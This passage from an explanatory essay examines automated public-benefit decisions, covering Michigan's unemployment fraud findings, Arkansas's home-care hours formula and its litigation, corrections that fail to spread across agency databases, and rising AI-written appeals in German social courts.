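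The agency could switch off the automatic findings at any time, and did so in August 2015, after about 22 months. That protected new claimants but did nothing for people the agency had already accused. In August 2017, Michigan's Talent Investment Agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

Claimants had also sued in 2015, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. People waited nearly nine years for the $20 million settlement that ended the case, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The school puts the number of wrongly accused people at about 40,000, so the settlement comes to roughly $500 per person, in addition to refunds.

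### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. For about 17 years, nurses used judgment to decide how many hours of help each person needed, up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by the legal research site Midpage (2017). In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began setting the hours with a scoring method called Resource Utilization Groups.

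The method sorted people into groups by their diagnosis and their answers to a questionnaire, and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Most people could now receive fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). A nurse still assessed each person but could no longer change the result, and so had lost even the formal override described for the housing office.

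The people who later sued had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size reduces eight hours a day to about four and a half. The nurses and the people they visited could see the effect at once, but only the department could change the method, and it had designed the programme so that nurses could not make exceptions.

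Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, sued in federal court in 2016, as Judge Marshall recorded in an order that year. In January 2017 seven people, represented by Legal Aid of Arkansas, brought a second case in a state court. They argued that the department had adopted the method improperly, because its public notice of the new programme had not mentioned the method. The state court temporarily stopped the department from reducing their hours. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that decision and ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. This let them challenge the method directly, without each arguing about their individual hours.

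The litigation also forced the state to explain the calculation, which exposed errors that individual appeals might never have uncovered. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, giving hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. A nurse who visited one of them could have seen that the hours were too few, but not that a coding error was the cause.

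In May 2018 the state court banned the formula because of the defective notice. Legal Aid wanted the department to return to the nurses' judgment, but the federal agency that helps fund the programme wrote that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The court could stop the formula, but the state and the federal agency decided what would replace it. When the department brought the formula back through an emergency rule, the judge held it in contempt, but the state's supreme court overturned that order in April 2019. The programme served 8,800 people at the time, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

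*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over automated systems, says the Arkansas dispute lasted seven years and lists the system's abandonment among the results. But the plaintiffs obtained a temporary order protecting them within about a year of losing hours of care. For someone who needs help to get out of bed, such an order matters more than a final judgment, because no court can give back the care they missed.

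### Corrections that stop at one database

Even a successful appeal may correct only one of the records that contain the mistake. Suppose the housing office has sent the warehouse worker's "usual income" of €2,000 to the offices that handle school meals, childcare fees and a heating allowance. The housing office then pays the €480 award that the tribunal orders, but the other three offices still have €2,000 recorded as the worker's income and may refuse help that depends on a low income.

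The correction may not reach the other offices. The tribunal ruled on the housing award, so the housing office may change that figure without changing the income record behind it. The other offices may have copied the record months ago and have no reason to check it again. Each of their decisions may also have its own appeal deadline, which could pass before the tribunal hears the housing case.

Some systems cannot remove a wrong decision, like the Dutch ones in which staff could only attach a note to it. A caseworker who opens the file can read the note, but a program that collects only the income figure will not read it. An AI agent could read the note and take it into account, or it could work from a summary that leaves it out.

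If five offices hold the wrong figure and each independently has an 80% chance of correcting it, the chance that all five do so is about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). To improve those odds, the housing office has to keep a list of everyone who received the figure, send them the correction, and ask each to confirm that they have reopened any decision based on the wrong figure. Otherwise the worker has to discover each consequence separately and appeal again.

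### People who appeal with AI

Few people appeal, partly because legal arguments are hard to write, and language models now write them cheaply. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could tell claimants who can't afford a lawyer what evidence would help, which deadlines apply and how to begin an appeal. Such help is needed in Germany, which has only about 1,600 specialist lawyers for social law, compared with more than 11,000 for employment law, according to figures in a Bundestag document.

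However, the volume of appeals may become a problem. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for public services in 12 countries where AI had made requests more numerous or more complex. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met the criteria. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Courts and legal services were the largest group, with 19 cases, and benefits accounted for nine.

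In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Schmitz and colleagues stress that their method cannot measure how much of any increase AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared. The collection also includes only cases where somebody noticed AI and said so publicly, so it probably misses some.

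They cite a report that some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI. That figure probably covers only urgent applications, in which people ask for a provisional ruling. The Sozialgericht Duisburg, one of these courts, reports in its *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) that urgent applications rose by 53.2%, from 705 to 1,080, but that new cases of all kinds rose by only 13.4%. A national survey cited in the Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) shows the same pattern, with urgent applications up 47% and ordinary lawsuits up 10%.

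Nobody counts how many of these applications AI wrote, and the federal government stated in 2026 that it had no concrete findings of a recent increase. AI is also not the only possible cause. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports figures from three advocacy groups showing that urgent cases against job centres rose by 125% and objections by 31% in the first seven months of 2026. One of the groups believes job centres have become much harsher. If so, more people have good reason to appeal, and AI makes it easier.

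Whether this strengthens outside correction depends on who appeals and how much a tribunal can handle. Suppose a tribunal can decide 200 appeals a month, takes them in random order, and corrects 80% of the wrong refusals it hears:

| Each month | Before AI | More appeals, same mix | More appeals, weaker mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals by people rightly refused | 50 | 150 | 600 |
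| Appeals the tribunal decides | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong refusals it corrects | 80 | 107 | 53 |

In both AI scenarios, three times as many wrongly refused people appeal. If the proportion of strong to weak cases stays the same, the tribunal corrects a third more errors than before, although a queue forms. If a larger share of appeals are weak, it corrects fewer errors than before, because people with good cases wait behind people without them.

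The German figures don't yet show which scenario is closer. In 2025 about a third of completed lawsuits against job centres led to a full or partial correction, and administrative errors or omissions accounted for half of the successful objections. Many people who challenge these decisions are therefore right. But these figures don't separate appeals written with AI from other appeals, and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had improved claimants' chances in the social courts.

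Judges in Duisburg report very long submissions in which the legal point is hard to find, and some that cite rulings that do not exist. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied people who sue in American federal courts without a lawyer. It found that, among complaints not written on a standard form, those flagged as AI-written contained 37% more citations for their length than other recent complaints. A court has to check each citation, whether or not it helps the claimant.

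The Duisburg court coped with its caseload in 2025. It issued 387 rulings on urgent applications, up from 246. The number of open cases grew by 4.4%, and lawsuits took slightly less time on average than the year before. This year will probably be harder. *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (ntv, 2026) reports that urgent applications more than doubled at a court in northern Germany. In *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, Rath (2026) reports that the president of the Federal Social Court has warned that such applications could block the courts.

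In November 2026 the justice ministers of the German states called for measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a fee, taz reported. Schmitz and colleagues expect such barriers to work and to be quick to introduce, but warn that they deter poorer people most. A fee filters applicants by their ability to pay, regardless of the merits of their case, and someone whose benefit has just stopped may be unable to afford even a small one.

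The judges' association NRV (2026) suggests helping people to file digitally instead. A guided form could have fields for the warehouse worker's last six months' pay and whether any of it was overdue. The tribunal could then read the answer on one line instead of looking for it in a 20-page submission. The form would also let the tribunal count appeals about the same error. If 300 tenants report overdue wages in one month, the tribunal can tell the system owner which instruction is probably wrong, and ask the agency to recheck the files of tenants who never appealed.
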